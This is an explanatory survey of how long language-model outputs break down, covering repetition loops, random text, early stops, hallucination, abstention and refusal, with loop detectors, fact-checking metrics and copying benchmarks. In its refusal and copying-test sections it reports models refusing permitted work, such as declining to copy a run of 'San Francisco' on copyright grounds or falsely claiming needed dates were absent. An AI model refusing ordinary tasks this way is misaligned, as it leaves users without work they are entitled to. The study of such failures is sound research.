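# How long language-model outputs break down: repetition, random text, refusal and hallucination

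## What long generation is and the ways it fails

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It uses the same procedure for a one-word answer and a novel-length document, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that the text will stay on topic, remain accurate or end. Long outputs may repeat endlessly, turn into random symbols, stop too early, run on too long or fill up with invented facts. Researchers use the term "degeneration" for the collapse into repetition or meaningless text.

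### How a model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, which may be words, parts of words or symbols. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. In an example from Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, "undoubtedly" is a single token despite its length, but "beeaaaach" is not in the vocabulary and is built from fragments. At the extreme, the fragments are single characters or bytes, so a model can spell anything, including nonsense.

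Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the words "So long and thanks for" and only four candidates for the next token. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

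Decoding is the rule that picks one token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same model with the same prompt produces the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" comes up about one time in three. Jurafsky and Martin point out a weakness in each rule. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling occasionally picks an unsuitable token, because the vocabulary holds so many of them that their very small probabilities add up.

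Temperature is a setting that moves the choice between these extremes. The program divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax. The four scores above give the following probabilities.

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

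As the temperature nears zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, so "temperature 0" is another name for greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, the model's scores for the tokens hardly affect which one is picked. Users cannot always adjust the setting. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores any temperature a user sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

Once decoding has picked a token, the program adds it to the end of the text and runs the whole computation again on the longer text. This process, called autoregressive generation, repeats until decoding picks the end token, a special token that marks the end of the output. At each step the model gives the end token a probability, as it does every other token, and the basic procedure has no separate check on whether the task is complete. Operators therefore also set an output limit, a number of tokens after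 which the system stops generation. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a maximum of 128,000 tokens for each of the company's current Claude models, and a developer can set a lower limit for any request.

### Output turns into input

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Chroma's technical report *Context Rot* (2025) states that "a model's output also belongs to its input". During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model instead predicts each token from the correct preceding text, regardless of what it would have written itself. Jurafsky and Martin explain this practice, which is usually called teacher forcing. When the model is in use, there is no correct text to return to, so a bad token stays in the input and the model predicts from it as it would from a good one.

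Repetition shows the effect most clearly. Suppose a model is describing a village and has just written "The street was empty." The percentages in this example are invented.

1. The context holds one copy of the sentence. Hundreds of other sentences could follow, and the chance of the same one again is 2 percent. Sampling happens to pick it.
2. The context holds two copies. It now resembles a refrain, or a page with a copying fault, and text of that sort often contains a third copy. The chance of one rises to 30 percent, and sampling picks it again.
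3. The context holds three copies. The chance of a fourth is 80 percent.

If the chance of another copy stayed at 80 percent, the model would write four more copies on average before it moved on. If the chance keeps climbing, the model may never move on. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the model cannot leave the loop once every token of the repeated sentence is the most probable one in its place. The rise in probability with each copy is called self-reinforcement. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a catalyst for loops that begin for other reasons. Each step of the example is a reasonable prediction of how such a text continues, but the model is predicting from repetition that it wrote itself.

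### The failures, one by one

A user might give a model a page of notes on a lighthouse at Marrick Head, an invented place, and ask for a 500-word history. The notes state that builders finished the tower in 1871, and they contain no names. The table shows seven possible outcomes. Five are always faults, but abstention and refusal are sometimes the right response.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
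|---|---|---|
| Loop | The output repeats the same or nearly the same text and seldom ends by itself | "The keeper lit the lamp at dusk. The keeper lit the lamp at dusk. The keeper lit…" |
| Random output | Words or symbols appear that neither the task nor the preceding text calls for | "The tower opened in 1871 and -le-le-07 gravel Tuesday" |
| Overrun | The output continues past the point where it should end | The history closes at 500 words, and a list of quiz questions about lighthouses follows |
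| Early stop | The output ends before that point | The history ends after 140 words, with the tower half built |
| Hallucination | The output states false or unsupported content as fact | "Its first keeper, Thomas Arkley, drowned in 1893" |
| Abstention | The model declines because it lacks the knowledge or evidence | "I can't name the architect, because the notes don't mention one" |
| Refusal | The model declines because it treats the request as disallowed or unsafe | "I can't write about coastal infrastructure, since it could be a target" |

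Some of these failures overlap. A loop does not need to be word for word. Pipis and colleagues show a trace in which a small model, working on a competition problem about pairing letters, keeps deriving the same fact in different words and only later starts repeating a single statement. Not all repetition is a loop, since songs have choruses and some tasks ask for repetition. Chroma had models copy long runs of one word with a single different word among them. For that task, the company could define random output as any word or sequence absent from the input, but that definition would not work for a short story.

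Hallucination can be judged against the facts about the world or against the evidence the model had. If Marrick Head were real and a Thomas Arkley had kept its light, the sentence about him would be true, but in a summary of those notes it would still be unsupported. Some authors call this failure "fabrication" or "confabulation".

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists the labels that the company's system attaches to each response to show why it ended. Separate labels mark a natural end, an output limit, a refusal and a full context window, which is all the text the model can take into account. The guide also describes an extreme form of early stop, in which the model ends its turn after two or three tokens and returns an empty response. These labels help, but they record only how the output stopped. A loop that ran into the limit gets the same label as a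 sound essay that needed more room, and a history full of invented keepers can be labelled as a natural end.

### Abstention and refusal

In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish refusal from abstention by the reason for declining. A model that refuses may be able to do what the user asked, while a model that abstains lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. For example, a model should refuse to give instructions for making a nerve agent, and abstain when asked how many sheep were in Yorkshire on a given day in 1312.

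*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention more broadly, as any refusal to answer, including refusals on grounds of harm. That definition suits a survey of everything a chatbot might turn down, but it doesn't suit the question of why some models guess where others don't answer, because a model with stricter safety rules would score as abstaining more without being any better at recognising when it lacks the answer.

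Abstention is the right response more often than the phrase "I don't know" suggests. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a large collection of test questions, sort the occasions into six groups:

- Nobody has an agreed answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience.
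- The context lacks a fact that the answer requires.
- The user's intention is unclear.

In their example of a missing fact, a dog owner states the prescribed dose of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but leaves out the dog's weight. Adding detail would make that question answerable, but it wouldn't help with a question whose answer nobody knows. Another case is ignorance, where the question is clear and the answer is on record, but the model never learned it. For this case, Wen and colleagues say that a system should abstain when its confidence in the answer is too low.

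Kirichenko and colleagues' definition of abstention includes replies that express uncertainty, point out what makes a question unanswerable or answer only part of it. This kind of abstention is the useful one for long outputs, because a model can write 2,000 sound words and leave one date unspecified. A less clear case is a reply in which the model declines to answer but then guesses anyway, which Wen and colleagues class as partial abstention.

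Abstention is a failure when the model could have given a reliable answer. In one example from Chroma, Claude Sonnet 4 was given a long chat history and asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. The model replied that the history did not include the dates, but it did, and the correct answer was six days.

Refusal can misfire in the same way. In Chroma's copying task, Claude Opus 4 once declined to copy a run of "San Francisco", saying the request might be a test of whether it would reproduce copyrighted text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sometimes responded to the task with only an apology and a statement that it could not help, which could be either a refusal or an abstention. Anthropic also has safety classifiers, separate from the model, that can return a refusal, and its *Handle streaming refusals* covers refusals that arrive partway through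 a response.

### Several failures in one output

A long output can pass through more than one of these states. The lighthouse history might be sound for 300 words, introduce the imaginary keeper, spend a paragraph on his drowning, and then repeat that paragraph until the limit. The hallucination contributes to the loop because the keeper becomes part of the context the model continues from. In a real example from Chroma's report, Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, was asked to copy 5,000 words, nearly all of them "golden". Part of its output was instead a random paragraph about not being in the mood, needing fresh air and perhaps going to the beach, which it then repeated nearly word for word, again and again.

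A single label for the whole text hides this sequence of failures. Someone who records only that the lighthouse history hit its limit will miss the invented keeper, and someone who checks only the facts may count his repeated drowning as forty separate claims. Where each failure began is often more informative than which one came last.

### Long input and long output

"Long" can describe what the model reads, what it writes or both. A question about one sentence in a 300-page contract has a long input and a short output. Writing a novel from a one-line prompt is the reverse, and copying a long list has a long input and a long output. In *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that long output should be studied as a subject of its own, and they set its lower bound at about 4,000 tokens, or 2,600 words. They chose that figure partly to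 match an existing test of long inputs and partly because users ask for texts that long. It is short by the standards of late 2026. At the same ratio of words to tokens, the 128,000-token output limit of the current Claude models is about 83,000 words.

The distinction between long input and long output blurs as the model writes, because its output becomes part of its input. By the 50,000th token of an answer to a short prompt, the model is reading almost 50,000 tokens of its own text. A fault at that point might come from the amount of text to read, from accumulated errors, or from difficulty keeping track of what remains to be done. Chroma's copying task cannot separate these causes, because its input and output grow together.

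Conversations add to the length less visibly. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, each reply becomes part of the input to the next turn, and input and output share one window, which holds up to a million tokens in the company's larger models. The window also has to hold the reasoning trace, the long chain of working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. A one-line reply may therefore come at the end of a very long output, and a loop in the trace can use up the limit before any answer appears.

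### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method detects all of these failures. Automatic detectors can count repeated phrases in thousands of outputs with little effort, but a loop detector will miss an invented date. Controlled tests such as copying have one right answer, so an experimenter can find the exact token at which the output goes wrong, though ordinary writing may not fail at the same point. Theory can show how errors could accumulate under stated assumptions, but its conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Experiments on loops can establish a cause by changing a single condition, such as the number of copies already in the context. Trials of remedies measure whether a change helps and whether it makes anything else worse. Checking a long answer claim by claim is the only way to find hallucination in fluent prose, and the results depend on the reference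 used. Comparisons between models show which ones abstain and which guess. To explain the difference, researchers have to look at training and at measurements inside the model, and they can usually take those measurements only on models they can download. Reports from everyday use reveal failures that researchers didn't think to test for, but they seldom record how many outputs went well, so they are weak evidence of how common a failure is.

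## How each failure is detected and scored

Every method of detecting these failures makes mistakes, and the failure rate a study reports depends partly on the method it used.

### Counting repeats

The simplest loop detectors count how often a sequence of tokens occurs. Pipis and colleagues labelled a reasoning model's answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. When they lowered the thresholds to 10 tokens and 10 occurrences, the share of answers labelled as looping for one model, QwQ-32B, rose from 4 to 49 percent. They read the additional cases and found that nearly all were false alarms, because mathematical working reuses the same expression many times while making progress.

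Tightening the rule from 20 occurrences to 60 had a smaller effect, lowering the rate by four percentage points or less for six of the nine models. But the rate for a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen fell from 37 to 22 percent, below that of a model that had looped less under the original rule, so the threshold can affect how models rank.

The rule can miss loops whose wording changes. In one of Pipis and colleagues' examples, a model counting eight-digit numbers reaches a contradiction, starts again and reaches the same one five more times. The rule is also slow to catch long loops, because a 1,000-token block takes almost 20,000 tokens to occur 20 times.

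Liquid AI finds the token where a loop begins so that it can train the model to write something else there. Its rule, described in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026), looks for a section that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters, then marks the first token of the first repeat.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma et al., 2026) compared this detector with human readers on 81 answers to requests for lists. The readers found repetition in 44. The detector flagged 26 of those and raised one false alarm, on a long run of separator characters. Of the 18 cases it missed, 12 were lists that had begun repeating a single answer. For example, a small Gemma 4 model, asked for the 88 constellations, gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. The number changes on each line, so the text never repeats exactly.

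Lazaridis and colleagues' own detector removes numbers before it compares lines. It flags four identical lines in a row, or a stretch of 5 to 40 tokens that repeats at least three times at the end of the output. It found 36 of the 44 cases but raised five false alarms, four of them on lines that were empty once the numbers were removed and so counted as identical. The sample deliberately mixed outputs that the detector had flagged with outputs that it had not, so neither result is a general error rate.

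Other papers add conditions. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) requires a 10-token sequence to occur three times within 100 tokens at equal spacing, which excludes phrases that recur only occasionally. *LoopGuard* (2026) requires a low share of distinct tokens, high compressibility and a length close to the output limit. Loop rates measured under such different rules are not directly comparable.

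### Checking length and compression

A repetition loop seldom ends by itself, so an output that reached its length limit may contain one. The system often records why an output stopped, but people may have only the saved text. Van Strien (2026) tested three short programs for that situation in *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop*, using the output of models that transcribe scanned pages.

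- **Shared maximum.** All the pages that hit the limit stop at the same token count. If two or more pages in a batch share the highest count, that count is probably the limit.
- **Count against the limit.** If the limit is known, the program splits the saved text into tokens again and counts them. The new count can differ slightly from the original, so the program allows a margin of eight tokens.
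- **Compression.** A compression program called zlib replaces repeated stretches with short references to earlier text. The check compresses the last 500 characters and flags the page if the result is less than 0.3 times the original size. It ignores texts under 3,000 characters.

| Check | Pages found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared maximum, original token counts | 768 of 768 | 0 |
| Shared maximum, counts from saved text | 719 of 749 | 0 |
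| Count against the limit | 721 of 749 | 0 |
| Compression | 736 of 749 | 51 in about 40,000 normal pages |
| Compression, second collection | 392 of 412 | 75 in 7,650 outputs |

The two length checks have other weaknesses. The shared-maximum check would wrongly flag two normal pages that tied for the longest, and it can't work on a single page because there is nothing to compare. Counting tokens against the limit works only with the limit the run actually used, and the model cards gave the right figure for 7 of 19 runs. Most of the loops that counting missed were extreme, such as one character repeated thousands of times, and they split into a different number of tokens when the text was tokenized again for counting.

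The compression check uses no information about the run. It compresses only the end of the output, because a correct transcription before a loop can make the whole text less compressible. Given a blank page from 1881, one model wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times, and the end of that output compressed to 0.116 of its original size.

The main result for compression is somewhat optimistic, because van Strien chose the thresholds on the same pages he used to test them. When he chose them on all but one of the models and tested them on the remaining one, the check found 99.6 percent of loops but raised 143 false alarms instead of 51. Tables with padding or empty cells are the most common cause of false alarms, accounting for 11 of the 12 that he read in the second collection. Another cause is dot leaders, the rows of dots between an entry and its page number. A correct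 transcription of a 1907 bird index scored 0.228 because dots and spaces made up three quarters of its last 500 bytes. The check also misses counting loops such as "779. S / 780. E / 781. S", because the changing numbers keep the text from compressing enough.

### Cut off is not the same as looped

The length checks show only that an output was cut off. On van Strien's book pages, the cause was nearly always a loop, because the limits were far above the length of a real page. On historical newspapers, 190 pages hit a limit of 16,384 tokens, and fewer than half of them were loops. The rest were dense pages with more text than the limit allowed. Dense pages need a higher limit, while looped pages need another attempt or a different model.

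*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) found a much closer match between hitting the token limit and looping. The study gave three small chat models questions in mathematics, code, medicine and other subjects, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. In the test set, 1,024 answers hit the limit, and human reviewers judged 1,001 of them to be loops. A rule that flagged every cut-off answer caught all the loops, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent or less, partly because the study counted an answer as healthy if it looped and then ended by itself.

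In the same study, a rule that counted repeated sequences found between 81 and 99 percent of loops, depending on the model, and flagged 2 to 3 percent of healthy answers. A rule that measured what share of recent tokens had also appeared shortly before found nearly every loop and flagged 4 to 5 percent of healthy answers. When loops are rare, the second rule can raise more false alarms than there are real loops. For the Swiss model Apertus, only 116 of roughly 3,600 test answers looped, so a false-alarm rate of 4.8 percent gives about 170 false alarms.

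Text-based rules usually detect repetition only after it has begun. De Negri and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity as it generates text. Among the loops it flagged, the simpler kind of probe gave its first warning before the loop began in 66 percent of cases for Apertus, 59 percent for Llama and 26 percent for Mistral. An operator could use such a warning to stop or redirect the model, although the study did not test that.

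### Scoring a copy

Exact match, the strictest score for copying, is 1 if the output is identical to the requested text and 0 otherwise. An output with one wrong word therefore scores the same as a complete collapse. Chroma instead used normalised Levenshtein distance for its repeated-word tests. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives a value from 0, for a perfect copy, to 1.

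Suppose a model has to copy 100 identical words and writes 200. Correcting the copy takes 100 deletions, so the distance, counted in words and divided by the length of the longer text, is 100/200 = 0.5. If the model stops after 50 words, correcting the copy takes 50 insertions, and the distance is again 50/100 = 0.5. Because an overrun and an early stop can get the same score, Chroma also reported the difference in word count, which is positive when the model writes too little and negative when it writes too much.

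The output limit also affects the score. Chroma let the models output up to twice as many tokens as the input contained, so a model that repeats the word until it reaches that limit gets a distance of about 0.5. With a limit of ten times the input, the same behaviour would score 900/1,000 = 0.9.

Edit distance is a poor measure of how well a model reproduced the one different word that Chroma hid among the identical ones. Replacing that word with the common one counts as one edit, but writing it one place too late counts as two, so a model scores better for losing the word than for misplacing it. Chroma checked separately whether the word was present and in the right position.

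### Checking a long text claim by claim

Fluent prose has no single right version, so fact-checkers split it into claims. The sentence "Its first keeper, Thomas Arkley, drowned in 1893" contains at least three: that Arkley was a keeper, that he was the first, and that he drowned in 1893. Factual precision is the share of these claims that evidence supports.

Min and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 with FActScore, which splits biographies into short factual statements and checks each against Wikipedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses. FActScore relies on a single page for its checks. It marked a true statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* as unsupported because the page it used, about one of the film's actors, did not mention it. Splitting can also produce a claim such as "The film was directed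 by Taylor Hackford", which can't be checked without knowing which film is meant.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, discards claims it considers irrelevant and searches Google for the rest, by default five times per claim. Zhao and colleagues found this slow and built a cheaper method, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for each claim that Wikipedia does not support. They compared the verdicts of all three methods with the majority verdict of three people on 786 claims from biographies.

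| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

Agreement figures also depend on how accurate the human annotators are. In an earlier comparison, which *MAD-Fact* (2025) cites, SAFE agreed with crowd workers 72 percent of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE's verdict was judged correct in 76, so human error accounted for part of the gap.

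Newer methods choose and check claims differently. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or contradict. Its developers argued that SAFE's relevance check throws out many claims worth checking, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) discusses this objection. FaStFact extracts claims from whole chunks of text and, according to *ElementCheck* (2026), skips the search when the checking model is already confident. *EAVer* (2026) describes a system that groups related claims and stores evidence for reuse. Its evaluation scores the splitting of text into claims separately from the verdicts, and missing or unnecessary claims lower the splitting score.

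The checking model and the source of evidence also affect the result. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) ran four methods on the same model, GPT-5.4, to remove differences between checkers. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) cites earlier work in which the verdicts changed with the source given to the checker.

Precision alone rewards a model for saying little. An answer with five claims, all supported, has 100 percent precision. An answer with 50 claims, 45 of them supported, has 90 percent precision, although it contains nine times as many supported claims. Recall measures how much of the relevant information an answer contains. SAFE sets a target number of supported claims, K, and gives full recall to any answer that reaches it. If K is 50, the short answer has 10 percent recall and the long one has 90 percent.

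The choice of K is partly arbitrary, and a trivial claim counts as much as an important one. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead uses documents about the question to list the facts a good answer should contain, then measures how many of them the answer covers. If the list includes unimportant facts, the score will penalise a sound answer for leaving them out.

Repetition can distort precision too. If 8 of an answer's 10 claims are supported, its precision is 80 percent. If the model then repeats one of the supported claims 40 more times, precision rises to 48 out of 50, or 96 percent. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes CORE, a method that limits this gain by selecting distinct and informative claims.

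### Scoring right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Short factual questions are simpler to score. Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. A penalised score subtracts points for wrong answers, here one point each.

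| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 30/40 = 75% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Score, +1 right and −1 wrong | 30 | 40 |

Model A has the higher accuracy, and model B has the higher penalised score. With a penalty of half a point per wrong answer, the two models tie at 45, and any larger penalty puts B ahead. The right penalty depends on the use. It should be larger for questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer can kill someone, than for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess is harmless.

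The penalty for a wrong answer also determines when guessing improves the expected score. If a model has a probability *q* of being right and a wrong answer loses *p* points, a guess earns *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) points on average. Abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better only when *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). This threshold is 50 percent with a one-point penalty and 75 percent with a three-point penalty. Accuracy has no penalty, so any guess with a chance of being right improves the expected score.

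The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Model A's rate is 75 percent, but only a third of its 90 answers were wrong. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If B learned the answers to all 40 questions on which it abstained, it would have 90 right and 10 wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise from 20 to 100 percent with no additional wrong answers, because the calculation leaves out correct answers and only the 10 errors would remain.

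*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, uses all three kinds of score. It classifies each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the right answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted). The instructions tell each model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, so the results depend on how well the model follows those instructions as well as on what it knows.

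A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by answering almost nothing, so the rate has to be read alongside accuracy. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, 1 percent, belongs to a model with only a billion parameters. A model that abstained from every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. It would also score zero on the index, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original test.

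### When a model does the grading

People cannot read every output in a large test, so researchers often use another model as the judge. Judges make mistakes, but they usually do better than counting shared words. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared a GPT-4o mini judge with ROUGE, a score based on the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Three people graded 200 answers to real search queries. Both methods flagged about 96 percent of the answers that people considered wrong. However, people considered only 40 percent of the answers flagged by ROUGE to be wrong, compared with 74 percent of those flagged by the judge. The sample contained many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the judge's error rate on ordinary answers may be lower.

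To detect loops, De Negri and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge, because counting repeats does not show whether the repetition is useful. For example, a search through candidate numbers may repeat one sentence pattern hundreds of times while testing a new number each time. The instructions suggested asking whether the answer would lose information if every occurrence but the first were deleted. Human reviewers confirmed 1,000 of the judge's 1,017 loop verdicts, and most of the 17 they overturned were lists or searches in which the repetition was still useful. The judge was less reliable about where a loop began. On ten of the Apertus answers, it placed the start 380 to 1,250 tokens later than the reviewer did.

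A detector can also seem more accurate than it is when it is scored against a model's labels instead of human ones. Lazaridis and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label 81 outputs that people had already labeled. The model agreed with the people on 75 of them, but the researchers' detector appeared to find 93 percent of the repetition when scored against the model's labels and 82 percent when scored against the human labels.

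### Outputs that never attempt the task

Some outputs can't be graded because they are empty, decline the task, or comment on it without doing it. Chroma excluded these outputs, and some made of random symbols, from its copying scores and separately reported how common they were. It dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo from the comparison because a content filter had blocked 60.29 percent of its outputs.

Excluding non-attempts avoids mistaking a safety filter for poor copying, but it can also make a model seem far more dependable than it is. Suppose a model attempts 40 of 100 copying tasks and its copies have an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The published score would be 0.95, but it would be 0.38 if each missing copy counted as zero. The distortion is worst when non-attempts become more frequent as texts get longer, because the score for the longest texts then omits the most failures.

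Other studies score refusals differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination, while AA-Omniscience counts an unanswered question as not attempted and deducts nothing for it. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent in the first study and zero in the second. Chroma's rule would exclude it from the average.

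## Controlled tests of copying and of writing to a set length

In a copying test, the right output is already in the prompt. The model doesn't have to look up or work out anything, so a failure means that it lost its place, altered the text, stopped at the wrong point or never attempted the task. Asking for a text of a given length is a less strict test because many texts would pass, but a program can still count the words.

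### Chroma's repeated-words test

The copying test that Chroma published in July 2025 used runs of one repeated word with a single odd word in each. The runs came in 12 lengths, from 25 to 10,000 words. In runs of up to 100 words, Chroma tried the odd word at every position, and in longer runs it moved the word in steps of about 1 percent of the length. This produced 1,090 prompts for each pair of repeated and odd words. The seven pairs, with the repeated word first, were apple/apples, apples/apple, golden/Golden, orange/run, orange/San Francisco, San Francisco/sf, and Golden Gate Bridge/Golden Gate Park. Each place name counted as one word.

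Chroma's copying test was meant to vary length while keeping difficulty constant. Copying 10,000 words takes no more knowledge or reasoning than copying 25, whereas in many tests of long inputs the longer versions are also harder. Chroma set the temperature to 0 and turned reasoning off or down to the lowest setting a model offered. It left out OpenAI's o3, which has no setting to cap the number of reasoning tokens.

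Every model copied less accurately as the runs grew. Models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the beginning, especially in long runs. In longer runs, models also often kept writing the common word past the end until they hit the output limit. Other failures occurred only in one model or one company's models.

| Model | Failure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
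| Claude Opus 4 | Commented on the text or declined, without copying it (2.89% of attempts) | Mostly from 2,500 words |
| GPT-4.1 | Refused (2.55%) | Mostly from about 2,500 words |
| Qwen3-8B | Did not attempt the task (4.21%) | |
| Qwen3-8B | Drifted into unrelated chatter | From about 5,000 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash | Wrote random words and symbols | From about 500 to 750 words |
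| GPT-4 Turbo | Overran | 50 to 250 words |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Stopped early | Above 500 words |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Doubled words, as in "Golden Golden" | At some point after the odd word |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Wrote "san Francisco" for "San Francisco" | Occasionally |

Claude Opus 4 often began by remarking that one word differed from the rest. Sometimes it then copied the text, and sometimes it stopped to ask whether the user wanted the difference corrected, even though the prompt had asked for the exact text. In another reply, it said it could not provide a perfect copy because the source contained an inconsistency.

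The percentages in the table are averages over all lengths, so they understate how often the models refused long texts. The four longest lengths supplied about 37 percent of the prompts. If nearly all of GPT-4.1's refusals were at those lengths, it refused about 7 percent of the long prompts. Length was not the only trigger. Claude Opus 4 declined to copy "San Francisco" on copyright grounds, describing the text as "sf" followed by 24 copies of the name. If that count was right, the prompt was one of the shortest in the test.

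Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the most varied random text. Partway through a run of 10,000 words, it followed "orange" with what looks like part of a web address for a 2021 news story about sheriff's deputies in Orange County. This random output was connected to the text before it, since "orange" is a plausible start for "orange-county" on a web page. Chroma also found that, in the GPT models, the position of the odd word correlated with the point where random words began, but did not pursue this.

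Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied more accurately than the later Claude models up to its output limit of 8,192 tokens. Not every model got steadily worse with length. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the requested word count on shorter texts and was most accurate at 500 words.

Chroma excluded non-attempts from its scores, which affects the comparison between models. Claude Opus 4's scores fell the most slowly of the Claude models, but it was also the only one of them that declined prompts. If its non-attempts were concentrated in the long prompts, counting them as zero would lower its score there by up to 8 percent. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Chroma does not explain what causes the failures. The company also sells retrieval software, which keeps prompts short by picking out the relevant parts of a collection of documents. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts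 are unreliable, although it published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

### Repetition is harder than length

Chroma varied the length of the text but always used repeated words, so its test could not show how much of the damage came from repetition. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, separated the two. They asked models to copy strings of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 trials at each length for each of three kinds of string:

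- **Random.** A program picked every letter independently.
- **Partly repeated.** The string consisted of blocks of a single letter, with an average block length of 101.
- **All identical.** One letter filled the whole string.

Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on long runs of one letter. Copying 300 b's was harder for these models than copying 3,000 random letters, although a person would find the random letters far more tiring.

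Three of Qwen3.5's replies to strings of 300 identical letters show the range of failures. One stopped early, one was empty, and one, a reply to 300 b's, was 79,984 characters long. Guo and colleagues had set an output limit of 20,000 tokens. At four b's per token, the long reply would have used 19,996 tokens, so the model apparently kept writing until it reached the limit.

Across all lengths, Qwen3.5 returned 112 empty replies. Of the 250 trials of each kind, 69 with identical strings (28 percent), 43 with partly repeated strings (17 percent) and none with random strings produced an empty reply. Guo and colleagues counted an empty reply as a failed copy, so their accuracy figures do not have the gap that Chroma's exclusions created. Their program removed quotation marks, spaces and any reasoning, then took the line of letters closest in length to the target, so adding an introduction did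 not lower a model's score.

The model has less to keep track of than the number of letters suggests. One of OpenAI's tokenizers, which split text into tokens, turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb", and 302 b's into the same 75 tokens followed by "bb". The model therefore has to reproduce the number of "bbbb" tokens and any leftover letters at the end.

Two conditions in the Guo test also overlap. The average block length is 101, so about three quarters of the 30-letter strings in the partly repeated group consist of a single block. The two groups become properly distinct only at greater lengths.

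Wen, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) ran a similar comparison in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, using strings of two symbols. To make one kind of string, a program started with a single symbol, wrote it twice with a random symbol in between, and then did the same with the result, so that "0" might become "010" and then "0100010". The finished string had many long passages that occurred more than once. A second kind consisted of the letters "a" and "b" in random order, with "a" making up about 95 percent.

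The strings had between 128 and 4,095 symbols. For each model, Wen and colleagues chose symbols that were single tokens in its tokenizer, so the model could not lose count because of how the tokenizer grouped characters. For the doubling strings, every model's output limit was at least twice the length of the longest string.

In a more practical task from the same study, models received a comma-separated list of 200 to 500 readings from a simulated physics experiment, such as the swing of a pendulum, and had to rewrite it as a Python list. The readings repeated every 2 to 10 values. The scoring compared only the numbers, not the formatting.

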